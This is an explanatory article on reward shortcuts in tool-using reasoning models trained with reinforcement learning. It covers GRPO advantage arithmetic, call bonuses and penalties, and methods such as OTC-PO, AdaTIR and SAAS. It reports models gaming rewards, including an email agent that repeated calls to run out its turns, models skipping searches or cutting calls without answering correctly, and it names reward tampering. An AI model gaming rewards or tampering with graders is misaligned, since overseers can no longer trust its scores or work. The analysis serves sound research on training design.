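# Reward shortcuts learned by tool-using reasoning models

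## How tool-using models are rewarded, and what counts as a shortcut

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Many reasoning models can also call tools between steps, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, and use the results as they continue. This is called tool-integrated reasoning. Developers teach it mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely.

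Designers want a model that looks things up and bases its answer on what it finds. But it is easier to score whether the last line matches an answer key, whether the transcript has the required layout, or how many tool calls it contains. If a model can earn the same reward with less than the intended work, nothing in training favours doing that work. Most documented cases date from 2025 and 2026. In these cases, models answer from memory when they could search, repeat calls, ignore results, run code that computes nothing, invent tool outputs, or paste in retrieved text. Which of these shortcuts a model learns depends on what the reward measures and at what point in the attempt.

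### One question, from prompt to reward

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng et al., 2025) trained language models to use a search engine and includes several complete transcripts. In one, the question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The prompt tells the model to reason whenever it receives new information, search as often as it likes if it lacks knowledge, and answer directly if it needs no more information.

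The model first writes that it has to identify the singer. It then writes a query between two markers, and the closing marker stops generation. Software outside the model extracts the query, sends it to the search engine and adds the top passages to the transcript. The first passage names Britney Spears. A second query, for her birthplace, returns a passage that mentions McComb, Mississippi. The model could stop searching here, but it runs a third search on where McComb is before writing its answer between a different pair of markers, which ends the attempt. If it had written neither a query nor an answer, the software would have inserted a line telling it to rethink. An attempt also ends if the model reaches the limit on actions without answering.

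A rollout is the whole transcript, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. Jin and colleagues exclude retrieved passages from the training loss because they come from the search engine, not the model. This is called loss masking.

At the end of the rollout, a program extracts the text between the answer markers and compares it with the key, "McComb, Mississippi". An exact match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Jin and colleagues use only this outcome reward, which scores the final answer alone. For comparison, they trained a model on the same data without a search engine. It mistook the singer for Beyoncé and answered "Houston", which would score 0. The score does not depend directly on the searches, so a rollout that skipped them and happened to answer "McComb, Mississippi" would also score 1.

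Many training recipes add auxiliary rewards, which score how the model worked and are computed from other parts of the transcript. A format check tests whether every opening marker in the transcript has a matching closing marker. A call bonus or penalty depends on the number of queries. A citation reward can be computed at every step. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to declare after each tool response whether the response helped and which items it relies on. A step scores +1 if the declaration parses, is consistent and names items the tool returned, and −1 otherwise. The rollout's citation score is the average over those steps.

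Ma and colleagues give the usual way of combining the parts:

R = λ·R_format + (1−λ)·R_answer

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the layout relative to the answer. With λ = 0.2, a well-formed transcript earns 1 if its answer is correct and 0.2 if it is wrong. With λ = 0, the formula reduces to a pure outcome reward.

A "format" reward can cover more than layout. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines accuracy and format in the same weighted way, with α as the weight on accuracy. Its format term starts at 1 and loses points for missing or unbalanced markers, for an empty answer, and if the model never searches. The last deduction effectively rewards the model for calling the tool, which the weighted formula alone does not show.

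A sum of this kind gives some reward to wrong answers. When a question is too hard for the model and every attempt fails, only the auxiliary part of the reward can still increase. Designers tend to accept this because the auxiliary part is small, but whether its effect on training is also small depends on how the training algorithm converts rewards into updates.

### How a bonus of 0.1 comes to count as much as a bonus of 1

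Much of the work on tool use relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect and judges each attempt against that prediction. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question, scores each of them, and judges every rollout against its own group:

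advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training applies each rollout's advantage to all the text the model wrote in that rollout. A positive advantage makes the text more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

Now suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and gets all eight wrong. Two of the attempts included a search, and the designers give a bonus of 0.1 for calling a tool. Those two attempts get a reward of 0.1 and the other six get 0, so the mean is 0.025. The two rewards of 0.1 are 0.075 above the mean. Dividing that by the standard deviation, which is about 0.043, gives the two attempts an advantage of about 1.73, while the other six get about −0.58.

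Raise the bonus to 1 and repeat the sum. The mean is 0.25, the standard deviation about 0.43, and the callers' advantage is again 1.73. The bonus multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, so it cancels. Two *correct* answers worth 1 each, in a group with no bonus at all, would also have received 1.73. In this group, then, the update pushes the model towards calling the tool exactly as hard as it would otherwise push it towards being right. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, with seven in the denominator where the calculation above has eight, gives 1.62. The cancellation is the same.)

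If a share p of the rollouts in a group earns the bonus, each of those rollouts gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p), regardless of the bonus's size. If only one rollout in eight earned the bonus by calling the tool, its advantage would be about 2.65.

The bonus has a different effect when a group contains some right answers. Suppose two of the eight rollouts are right without a call and score 1 each, two are wrong with a call and score 0.1 each, and four are wrong without a call and score 0. The right answers now get an advantage of about 1.72, the wrong answers with a call −0.42, and the wrong answers without one −0.65. The bonus still reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, but training no longer pushes the model towards wrong answers that include calls. The danger is therefore in questions that the model always fails, where the answer reward does not vary within the group. *MO-GRPO* (2025)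 reports a related pattern in training with several rewards at once, where GRPO tends to optimise the reward that varies most within the group and neglect the others.

Groups in which every answer is right have the same weakness. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) added a small preference among answers that agreed with the majority and capped the adjustment at 0.05 so that it could never lift a minority answer above a majority one. They note that the coefficient still approximately cancels in unanimous groups. The cap therefore does not limit the size of the update in those groups.

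The most direct test of whether this arithmetic does damage in practice is Wang (2026), *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, for predicting the next observation. Under standard GRPO, a four-billion-parameter model ended with perfect predictions but about 1% success. It had settled into predictable situations where no task got done. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success was 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the extra reward. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages reached ±5 to ±9 with the division and about ±0.1 without it. (They can exceed 1.73 because the software pools up to 200 individual steps into one group.) With the division in place, cutting the coefficient to a tenth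 of its original value did not shrink the amplified advantages, and the run still collapsed.

Wang also tried random noise with the same variance, which the model could not deliberately earn. Success fell to 23.4%, but the failure did not become permanent. This suggests that amplified noise slows learning, while an amplified reward that the model can influence does a separate harm by giving it something else to learn.

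This controlled, single-factor comparison is about the best evidence available on the mechanism. However, it comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, the rescued run used a single random seed, and the extra reward was for predictions rather than tool calls. Wang also points out that the cancellation holds only while the bonus accounts for most of the spread in rewards within the group. If another term of similar size also varies, such as a penalty for invalid actions, the coefficient matters again.

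### Variants that keep the bonus small

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this under the name Dr. GRPO because the division gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always answered right or nearly always answered wrong, a concern unrelated to bonuses. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that the division turns very small differences in reward into values of order one. It found that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division makes updates noisier on prompts whose rewards barely differ.

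In the example with eight wrong answers, the two callers get an advantage of 0.075 under Dr. GRPO. With a bonus of 1 they would get 0.75, so a small bonus keeps the update small. But when a group has no right answer, the whole update still pushes the model towards the bonus, and this weak push may add up over thousands of questions.

Another variant, DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), discards such groups. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its rule as an accuracy filter that drops a question from the batch if all its answers are right or all are wrong.

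| Method | Callers' advantage, bonus of 0.1 | Callers' advantage, bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (divide by the group's standard deviation) | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Dr. GRPO (subtract the mean only) | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| DAPO (drop groups with no right answer) | no update | no update |

Implementation details can undo the protection in the last row. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes DAPO as discarding groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero. When rewards depend only on whether the answer is right or wrong, this rule is equivalent to the accuracy filter. Once a bonus is added, the two rules can give different results. The eight wrong answers have an accuracy of zero, so the accuracy filter discards them, but their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.043, so the other rule keeps them. According to *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*,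 a reference page for NVIDIA's training library, dynamic sampling selects prompts with a non-zero standard deviation. If that standard deviation is calculated with the bonus included, the group stays in.

Practitioners can turn off division by the standard deviation with one setting. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that the size of the updates then depends directly on the raw scale of the rewards. It also describes a compromise that takes the mean from the group and the standard deviation from the whole batch. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.4, the callers in the example would get about 0.19.

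The division can also help a model learn a reward its designers intended, such as one for correct formatting. *GDPO* (2026) tested removing it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format, and averaged the results over five runs. Standard GRPO raised correct formatting from 4.74% to 76.33%. Without the division, correct formatting ended at 0%, while average accuracy hardly changed (29.26% against 30.18%). Anyone who removes the division therefore has to check both whether this reduces an unwanted bonus and whether the model still learns the intended rewards.

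### Three conditions for a shortcut

A reward shortcut is a behaviour that raises the reward, skips the work the designers meant to reward, and became more frequent because training reinforced it. Many reward functions have flaws that allow such shortcuts, but a model that behaves oddly has not necessarily learned one.

Each condition needs different evidence. Scoring rollouts with and without the behaviour under the same rule can often show whether it earns more reward. Judging whether the model did the work requires a statement of what the work was, which designers do not always supply. Ma and colleagues supply one for their setting, where the answer should depend on what the tools returned. They call it tool-call hacking when a model collects the format and answer rewards without that dependence. Showing that training reinforced the behaviour requires at least a comparison with the model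 before training. A better test is to train a second model without the suspect reward and check whether the behaviour still appears.

Errors caused by lack of skill score poorly on the reward, which distinguishes them from shortcuts. Jin and colleagues ask their model about the debut album by the band Weezer, for which the answer key is "The Blue Album". The model retrieves a passage containing that phrase and repeats it in its reasoning, but answers "Weezer" and scores 0. In another transcript, the model has to find the director of a film. It sends the same query twice, gets the same useless passage, and names the wrong man. Repeating the query gains it nothing, because this reward doesn't count tool calls. If the reward included a bonus for calls, the repetition could be a shortcut and would need closer examination.

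An ordinary hallucination is a false statement that a model makes confidently because its memory is wrong or missing. The Beyoncé answer is an example, and it earns no reward under exact match. A false statement becomes part of a shortcut only when it is rewarded, for instance when a format check accepts text that merely looks like evidence.

The third search in the Curious transcript is harmless inefficiency, since the model had already found the answer. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as self-verification, though it could also be called redundant. The answer rested on retrieved text, so the model had done the intended work, and the extra search added nothing to the score. Such searches may still have become more frequent during training, because GRPO gives every part of a successful rollout the same advantage and can therefore reinforce redundant steps along with useful ones.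 Growth in a behaviour during training is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless there are also signs that the behaviour increased the reward.

When a model takes a shortcut, the grader runs as written on an untouched answer key, and the fault is in what the designers chose to measure. A model tampers when it interferes with the measurement by editing the key, rewriting the tests or altering the recorded score. Ma and colleagues likewise distinguish reward hacking through a badly specified objective from reward tampering. Designers can close a shortcut with a better reward, but to prevent tampering they should keep the grader out of the model's reach. Ma and colleagues also separate out goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns to pursue a different goal even though the feedback during training was correct.

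The definition is hardest to apply when a model knows the answer to a question and gives it without searching. Under the prompt that Jin and colleagues used, this is not a shortcut. The instructions allow a direct answer when the model needs no outside knowledge, and the model earns the reward by answering correctly.

Under the reward used by Ye and colleagues, answering directly is also not a shortcut, because skipping the search lowers the reward. A rollout is suspicious there if the model already has the answer, sends a query to avoid the penalty, and ignores the result. Such a query raises the reward without contributing to the answer, and it is a shortcut if training made queries like it more common.

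Answering directly from memory becomes a shortcut when the task is to report what the sources contain, as in a literature review or a research assistant whose users will check the references. An outcome reward gives full reward for a correct answer even if the model never read the sources, and a model that learned to work this way will keep doing so when its memory is out of date. The transcript could be identical to one produced under Jin and colleagues' prompt, where a direct answer is not a shortcut. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing what the designers asked for and how often the model answered this way before training began.

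## Answering from memory instead of searching

Two kinds of reward can lead a model that knows how to search to answer from memory instead. An outcome reward gives a remembered answer the same score as a researched one, so the model gains nothing from the search itself. If the reward also includes a penalty for each call, the remembered answer scores higher. The evidence is stronger for call penalties, which several teams have seen reduce tool calls, while outcome rewards in the same studies mostly made models search more.

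### When memory is good enough

Suppose a model was trained on text that ends in December 2024. If someone asks who was pope in 1990, it can answer John Paul II from memory, and a search would only add delay because that answer will never change. If someone asks who is pope today, its answer from memory would be Francis, who died in April 2025. A search would turn up Leo XIV, who was elected the following month. The model may be equally confident in both answers from memory, but only the second needs checking.

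Training can easily fail to teach the difference. If the answer key dates from 2024, "Francis" scores 1 whether or not the model searches. An old search index makes this worse, because the search also returns Francis. In *SAAS*, a method for cutting needless searches, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, search a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. The search engine could therefore never give the models newer information than they already had. Under those conditions, training doesn't reward a model for treating questions about current office-holders differently from questions about 1990.

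A designer who wants correct answers with few searches should be happy for the model to answer the 1990 question from memory. For the question about the current pope, the designer presumably wanted the model to check. If a model learned to skip that check because grading against the answer key never penalized skipping it, the model has learned a shortcut.

### Outcome rewards mostly increase searching

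Let q be the probability that the model answers correctly from memory, and s the probability that it answers correctly after searching. Under an outcome reward, q and s are also the expected rewards, so training favours searching to the extent that s exceeds q.

Suppose a model attempts one question eight times. It searches in four attempts and gets all four right, then answers from memory in the other four and gets three right. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of about 0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65. The average advantage is about +0.38 for the searching attempts and −0.38 for the memory attempts, so the update makes searching more likely. If all eight answers had been right, every advantage would be zero and training on them would not change the model's habits.

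An outcome reward should therefore make a model answer from memory more often only where searching makes it less accurate, for instance because the search engine returns misleading passages. On the usual benchmarks, searching makes the model more accurate. Tang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 29.1% over seven question-answering benchmarks without search, and 42.9% after training with the Search-R1 recipe of Jin and colleagues.

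The training curves are consistent with this. When Tang and colleagues trained a model with an outcome reward alone, the share of rollouts without any search fell almost to zero by step 50. The share of searches made after the model already had enough evidence rose to about 50%. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) retrained Search-R1 as a baseline for their own method. A seven-billion-parameter version averaged 3.7 searches per question on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one page. They interpret this as the model relying on the search tool for work it could have done itself.

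None of these runs shows a model learning to skip searches under an outcome reward. The reward gave no incentive to search, but it also didn't penalize searching, and models searched too much. The missing incentive is more worrying for tasks where answers from memory score nearly as well against the answer key as answers from search, and where the designer wanted the search for other reasons, such as checkable references.

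Designers can also act before the problem appears. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) split training into two stages. The first rewarded the model for retrieving at least once and following the format, regardless of its answer, and only the second rewarded the answer. This gets a model to search when it otherwise might not, but in the second stage an answer from memory again receives as much reward as one found by searching. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead filtered the questions, sampling ten answers to each from the untrained model and discarding any question it got right even once.

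With this kind of filtering, q is close to zero when training starts, so guessing earns almost no reward, but q may rise during training. In Tang and colleagues' training run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. A filter applied once, before training, would miss the questions that became answerable later.

### The break-even point under a call penalty

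Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, each call costs c, and the model needs k calls to research the question. Searching has an expected reward of s − kc and answering from memory has an expected reward of q. Searching is a loss whenever

q > s − kc

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each search carries a penalty of 0.05, and one search gives the model an 80% chance of being right, the model should answer from memory only when its chance of being right without searching is above 75%. That threshold seems reasonable. But if the penalty is 0.2 and the question takes two searches to reach the same 80%, the threshold drops to 40%. A model with a 45% chance of being right from memory would then get more reward on average by not searching, even though its answer would probably be wrong.

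On a harder question, three searches might bring the chance of success to only 30%. A penalty of 0.1 per search then cancels the expected gain, so the threshold is zero and a guess with any chance of being right beats searching. A flat penalty therefore discourages searching most on questions that take several searches and may still go wrong, where memory is often least useful.

*Learning When to Use Tools*, Srinivasan's student report for Stanford's CS224R course, provides data for checking this calculation. The agent is a neural network with about 6,000 parameters, not a language model. Its artificial tasks require arithmetic, fact retrieval or both, and it can think, use a calculator, look up a fact or answer. Srinivasan fixed its chance of being right without tools at 0.9 on easy tasks, 0.5 on medium ones and 0.1 on hard ones. Calling the right tools raises that chance to about 1. Every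 step also carries a penalty of 0.01, which has to be added to the penalty for each call.

On an easy task that needs one tool, the call raises the chance of success by 0.1 and lowers the reward by the penalty plus 0.01, so it stops being worthwhile at a penalty of 0.09. If the task needs both tools, two calls together produce the same 0.1 gain, so the limit is 0.04 per call. The table lists these predicted limits beside the average number of calls Srinivasan's agents made over three training runs.

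| Difficulty | Limit, one call | Limit, two calls | Calls at 0.05 | Calls at 0.10 | Calls at 0.30 | Calls at 0.50 | Calls at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.49 | 0.24 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

With no penalty, the agents made about 1.3 calls per task at every difficulty. With a penalty, they made close to the average number of calls expected from the limits. At 0.30, for example, an agent should stop calling tools on medium tasks that need two calls but continue on those that need one. That would leave about 0.7 calls per medium task, and the agents made 0.71. The largest difference was on easy tasks at 0.05, where the agents made 0.54 calls instead of the expected 0.7 or so. On hard tasks at 0.30, they also made slightly fewer calls than expected,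 1.16 instead of about 1.3. At a penalty of 1, they never called a tool, and accuracy over all tasks fell from 99.8% to 53.5%.

Srinivasan recommends a penalty of about 0.1 per call as the best compromise in this environment. But that recommendation is based on a measure that subtracts 0.1 from accuracy for each call, so agents trained with a penalty of 0.1 were optimising nearly the same quantity they were evaluated on. In other environments, the right penalty depends on the actual cost of a call.

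Another experiment removed the option of answering without a tool, which set q to zero. The formula then predicts that a single call stays worthwhile until the penalty approaches 1. As predicted, the agents made about one call per task at every penalty up to 0.5 and stopped calling only at 1. Filtering out questions that a model can answer from memory should therefore make a call penalty less harmful, at least on questions that one search can answer.

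This confirms the arithmetic only in a setting designed to match its assumptions. A language model isn't given its own q and s, so it has to learn through training which questions it can safely answer without searching.

### What penalties did to language models

Tang and colleagues tried to reduce excessive searching with a fixed penalty on search calls. The model searched far less, but its accuracy ended up below that of the model trained on the outcome reward alone, and training collapsed at around step 250. They attribute this to the uniform penalty discouraging necessary searches as well as unnecessary ones.

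The way GRPO scales rewards may have added to the damage. Suppose all eight attempts at a question fail, four after two searches each and four with no search. With a penalty of 0.1 per search, the searching attempts score −0.2 and the others 0, and GRPO scales these to advantages of −1 and +1. A penalty of 0.01 gives the same advantages, because the scaling cancels the size of the penalty just as it cancels the size of a bonus. A designer who used the break-even formula to choose a safely small penalty would therefore still push the model hard away from searching on every question it always gets wrong.

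Wang and colleagues ran into a related problem while designing a reward for efficient tool use. They first tried adding together two scores, one for a correct answer and one for making few calls. They report that the model then raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. This is the purest form of the shortcut, but the only evidence for it is a footnote without numbers.

A penalty can also arise without anyone writing one. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind *Proof-of-Use*, describes a model trained to reward good calls. The team had DeepSeek-R1 label 10,000 search transcripts, marking each call 1 if it was both necessary and well formed, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a three-billion-parameter model on the labels to score every call during reinforcement learning.

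Later calls tended to get lower scores, because errors build up over a transcript. If one rollout makes a single call that scores 0.9, and another makes two calls that score 0.9 and 0.6, standard GRPO pools all three scores and subtracts their mean, 0.8. The 0.6 call then gets −0.2 before scaling, even if 0.6 is a good score for a second call. The model can avoid such negative values by making fewer calls. When Ma and colleagues instead compared each call only with calls at the same position in other rollouts, the average number of calls per question rose from 2.36 to 2.72, and accuracy from 41.18% to 42.47%.

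This supports the claim that models cut calls to escape a penalty, but it isn't evidence of answering from memory, since a model that averages 2.36 searches is plainly still searching. The pooled scoring also cut calls most on simple questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries that usually need one lookup, the averages were 1.99 and 2.59. On MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together, they were 3.01 and 3.19. (There is a further oddity in the call counts. Ma and colleagues label them as PPO runs, although pooling scores across a group is a feature of GRPO.)

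### Rewarding few calls only when the answer is right

Wang and colleagues eventually settled on OTC-PO (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization), which multiplies the two scores instead of adding them as their first attempt did. A wrong answer scores 0 however few calls it took. A right answer scores up to 1, and the score falls as calls increase. In the PPO version, with the constant they used for search, a right answer scores 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.59 with three.

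On the hard question above, where three searches succeed 30% of the time, this raises the expected reward for searching from zero under the flat penalty to 0.3 × 0.59, or about 0.18. Searching is now better than giving up, and guessing is better than searching only if the guess has more than about an 18% chance of being right.

The GRPO version adjusts the standard to each question by recording the fewest calls with which any attempt has answered it correctly. Correct answers that match this record get the full reward. If the record is one call, a correct answer after two earns 0.87. This is more lenient on questions that need several searches, but Wang and colleagues keep the record throughout training, so one lucky guess without searching sets it to zero permanently. From then on, every correct answer based on a search earns less than the full reward, even if guessing would fail nine times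 in ten. Fang and Sun (2026) similarly argue in *AdaTIR* that the fewest calls seen in a group are a biased estimate of how many the question needs.

The results vary with the model and the training algorithm. The table gives a selection, with accuracy measured by exact match.

| Model and algorithm | Benchmark | Search-R1 | OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO | HotpotQA | 38.0%, 3.74 searches | 38.3%, 1.46 searches |
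| 3B, GRPO | HotpotQA | 31.2%, 1.80 searches | 36.5%, 1.39 searches |
| 3B, PPO | Natural Questions | 40.3%, 1.74 searches | 35.5%, 1.01 searches |
| 7B, GRPO | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.0%, 2.52 searches | 31.1%, 0.94 searches |

The first row is the best case for the method. The model made fewer than half as many searches and lost no accuracy, so the searches it skipped were mostly unnecessary. It still searched more on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions (1.46 against 1.04), as one would hope. The last row is more troubling because the trained model averaged less than one search on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from different articles, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Some of the searches it skipped there were probably needed.

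Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to call tools only when necessary. Some of the reduction in searches may come from that instruction, and the comparison with Search-R1 cannot show how much.

### Making the penalty depend on the question

A better penalty would apply only where the model doesn't need the tool. Fang and Sun estimate this from the share of attempts at a question that succeed. If more than 20% succeed, AdaTIR treats the question as easy and penalizes the successful attempts for their tool calls. It doesn't penalize calls on harder questions.

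They also deal with GRPO's weakness in groups where nearly every attempt is right. A correct attempt with more calls than average can get a negative advantage there, so that training discourages a right answer. Fang and Sun compute separate advantages for correctness and efficiency, and cap the efficiency part at 99% of the size of the correctness part plus a constant. (If every attempt is right, the correctness part is zero and only the constant limits the penalty, so the protection then depends on keeping that constant small.)

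Most of the tests use mathematics, with Python as the tool. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a seven-billion-parameter model went from 0.83 calls per problem to 0.02, and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the model kept using the tool where it was useful, with calls falling only from 2.02 to 1.45 per problem and accuracy rising from 33.8% to 37.1%.

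Comparing results with and without the cap tests more directly whether the cap restored lost calls. Fang and Sun did this with a smaller model that could make at most one call per problem. On AIME 2025, the ordinary GRPO model averaged 0.97 calls and solved 26.7% of the problems. Putting the penalty straight into the reward reduced this to 0.27 calls and 20.0%. With the cap, the model averaged 0.70 calls and solved 26.7%. This is consistent with the cap restoring lost calls, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference in accuracy is two problems.

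Doing arithmetic without Python also differs from answering a factual question without a search. A model can get a sum right every time by working it out, and the answer won't change, but it can't work out who the current pope is.

Fang and Sun ran one small test of AdaTIR on search, using a three-billion-parameter model and the Search-R1 setup. Searches per question fell from 1.00 to 0.95, and average accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. They suggest the effect was small because they evaluated the models after only 200 training steps, as longer runs tend to collapse, and because factual questions need outside information more often than mathematics needs code. The baseline also made almost exactly one search per question on every benchmark, including those that need several facts, so the drop of 0.05 is weak evidence about whether AdaTIR teaches a model which questions need a search.

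The *SAAS* method tests this more directly. For each training question, the model makes one set of attempts without search and another with search available. A question counts as not needing search if at least two attempts without it are correct, and as needing search if none of those are correct but at least one attempt with search available is. All other questions count as undetermined.

Tang and colleagues then set the search penalty according to this classification and apply it only to fully correct answers. They penalize every search on questions that don't need one, but on questions that do, they penalize only searches beyond the smallest number that produced a right answer in the group. Undetermined questions carry no penalty. Because the model makes fresh attempts throughout training, the classification changes as the model learns.

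The model also trains on answer accuracy alone at first, and the penalty begins only after its validation score stops improving. Searches climbed to about 2.0 per question in the first stage and fell below 1.0 in the second. Accuracy dipped slightly and then held steady, without the collapse that followed the fixed penalty.

Tang and colleagues tested each part of the method by removing it. With a three-billion-parameter model, the full method reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy fell to 40.9% with 0.95 searches. When the questions were classified only once, before training, accuracy was 42.8% with 1.07 searches. The full method's higher accuracy with slightly more searches is the best evidence in any of these studies that a change to the training restored needed searches.

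At seven billion parameters, *SAAS* averaged 48.7% with 0.97 searches, while HiPRAG, a competing method that scores individual search steps, averaged 49.8% with 2.19. The gap was much wider on Natural Questions, where *SAAS* scored 47.8% with 0.74 searches and HiPRAG scored 56.0% with 1.96. The two methods differ in more than their search counts, but this result suggests that *SAAS* sometimes skips a search it needs. Tang and colleagues' two measures of search behaviour would not reveal this. One counts searches on questions that the model could answer unaided, and the other counts searches made after it has enough evidence, so a model that never searched would score perfectly on both.

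The pope question also shows a problem with how *SAAS* decides that a search is unnecessary, which is by comparing the remembered answer with the training key. If the key is old enough to list Francis as pope, two remembered answers are enough to classify the question as not needing a search, and every search on it then lowers the model's reward. OTC-PO has the same weakness, since one correct answer without a search sets its standard to zero calls. Both methods would train a model not to check the facts most likely to have changed. Testing for this would require questions whose answers changed after the model's training data ends, and a search index recent enough to contain the new answers.

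## Repeating tool calls to collect a bonus

If a model searches too little, its designer can reward it for searching more. The model may then make calls whether or not the results are useful, because each call or extra turn adds to its reward. Penalties on calls produce the opposite problem, tool avoidance.

The clearest reported case is an engineering anecdote about an email agent, and it includes no numbers. The research projects ReZero and Pangu DeepDiver also rewarded searching, and they describe their rules in enough detail to calculate the reward for a pointless query. Both report higher accuracy, but neither gives clear evidence that a model repeated calls to collect the bonus.

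### Retries, repeats and overuse

Suppose someone asks an email agent when Sherry is moving to Portland. The agent searches for "Sherry Portland move", finds nothing, and tries "relocation Oregon". This is a legitimate retry because the second search could find messages that the first could not. Sending "Sherry Portland move" again would return the same empty list, since the inbox has not changed. An identical retry makes sense only if the tool is unreliable, for example when a web search times out.

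A pointless repeated call counts as this shortcut only if the reward encouraged it. Models also overuse tools when there is no bonus, as in the outcome-only run by Tang and colleagues. A talk summary from AI Engineer (2025), a conference series, links repeated calls to domain shift, where the model works in an environment unlike those it was trained in.

### The email agent that ran out its turns

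OpenPipe, a company that develops software for training agents, built ART·E, an agent that answers questions about a user's email. ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025) summarises the project. The agent started as Qwen2.5-14B and worked on inboxes from the public archive of Enron emails. It had three tools, for searching, reading a message and submitting an answer. Each attempt ended when the agent submitted an answer or passed ten steps. A second language model checked the answer against a reference answer.

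In one early experiment, OpenPipe gave partial credit for taking more turns, hoping the agent would explore more. Instead, the agent learned to repeat its last tool call until it reached the turn limit. The agent was searching a fixed database of emails, so repeating a search or rereading a message could not give it any new information.

ZenML doesn't give the size of the credit, but a rough calculation shows how small it could have been. Suppose a right answer earns 1, each turn earns b, and the agent normally needs three turns to search, read and answer. If its chance of being right is q, its expected reward is q + 3b. Repeating a call for all ten turns earns 10b and gives up the chance of a right answer. Repetition therefore earns more when

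b > q / 7

An agent that is always right would need a credit of more than 0.14 per turn to prefer repetition. But ART·E was right only about 40% of the time at the start of its main training run, according to a chart in Corbitt's talk *How to Train Your Agent* (2025). At that accuracy, a credit of 0.06 per turn would be enough.

On questions that the agent always failed, an even smaller credit could have had a large effect. OpenPipe trained with GRPO and sampled four attempts per question. If all four fail and one runs for ten turns while the others stop after three, standard GRPO scaling gives the long attempt an advantage of 1.73, regardless of the credit's size.

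The agent could have earned even more by repeating its call for nine turns and submitting an answer on the tenth. ZenML's description suggests that the agent didn't learn to do this. Copying the previous call is easier than counting turns, and an agent that expects its answer to be wrong loses little by not giving one.

This is an engineer's report of one abandoned experiment. It gives no count of repeated calls and no comparison with an otherwise identical run without the credit. The explanation is plausible because the behaviour fits the reward so closely, but this case can't show how often such credits cause repetition or how large they have to be to cause it.

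OpenPipe later gave the agent a bonus for using fewer turns. Corbitt explains that this bonus was much smaller than the reward for a right answer and was mainly meant to favour the shorter of two correct attempts. The average number of turns rose above six early in training, then fell below that of every prompted model in the comparison. The finished agent answered 96% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for OpenAI's o3. Corbitt credits the bonus for the fall in turns, but the agent was also learning to choose better keywords, and he reports no run that separates the two effects.

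### ReZero's bonus for each retry

Dao and Le (2025), in *ReZero*, set out to make a model persist when its first query fails. They added a reward for each search after the first, on condition that the attempt ends with a properly formatted answer. The answer does not have to be right. With n searches and a bonus of b for each retry, the rule is

R_retry = b × (n − 1) if the attempt ends in a well-formed answer, and 0 otherwise

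The abstract describes this as a reward for retrying after an unsuccessful search. The rule doesn't check whether the earlier search failed or whether the new query differs from the old one.

The paper gives no value for the retry bonus, b. If b were 0.1 and a right answer earned 1, a model with a limit of 20 turns could send the same query 19 times, answer wrongly on the last turn, and earn 1.8 from 18 retry bonuses. A model that answered correctly after one search would earn 1.

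Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question. Two are right after one search, four are wrong after one search, and two send the same query 19 times before giving a wrong answer. GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of about 0.40, the wrong answers after one search −0.93, and the repeated-search attempts 1.46. Unlike a single bonus of 0.1, a bonus for every call can add up to more than the reward for being right, so training can reinforce repeated calls even when the group contains some right answers.

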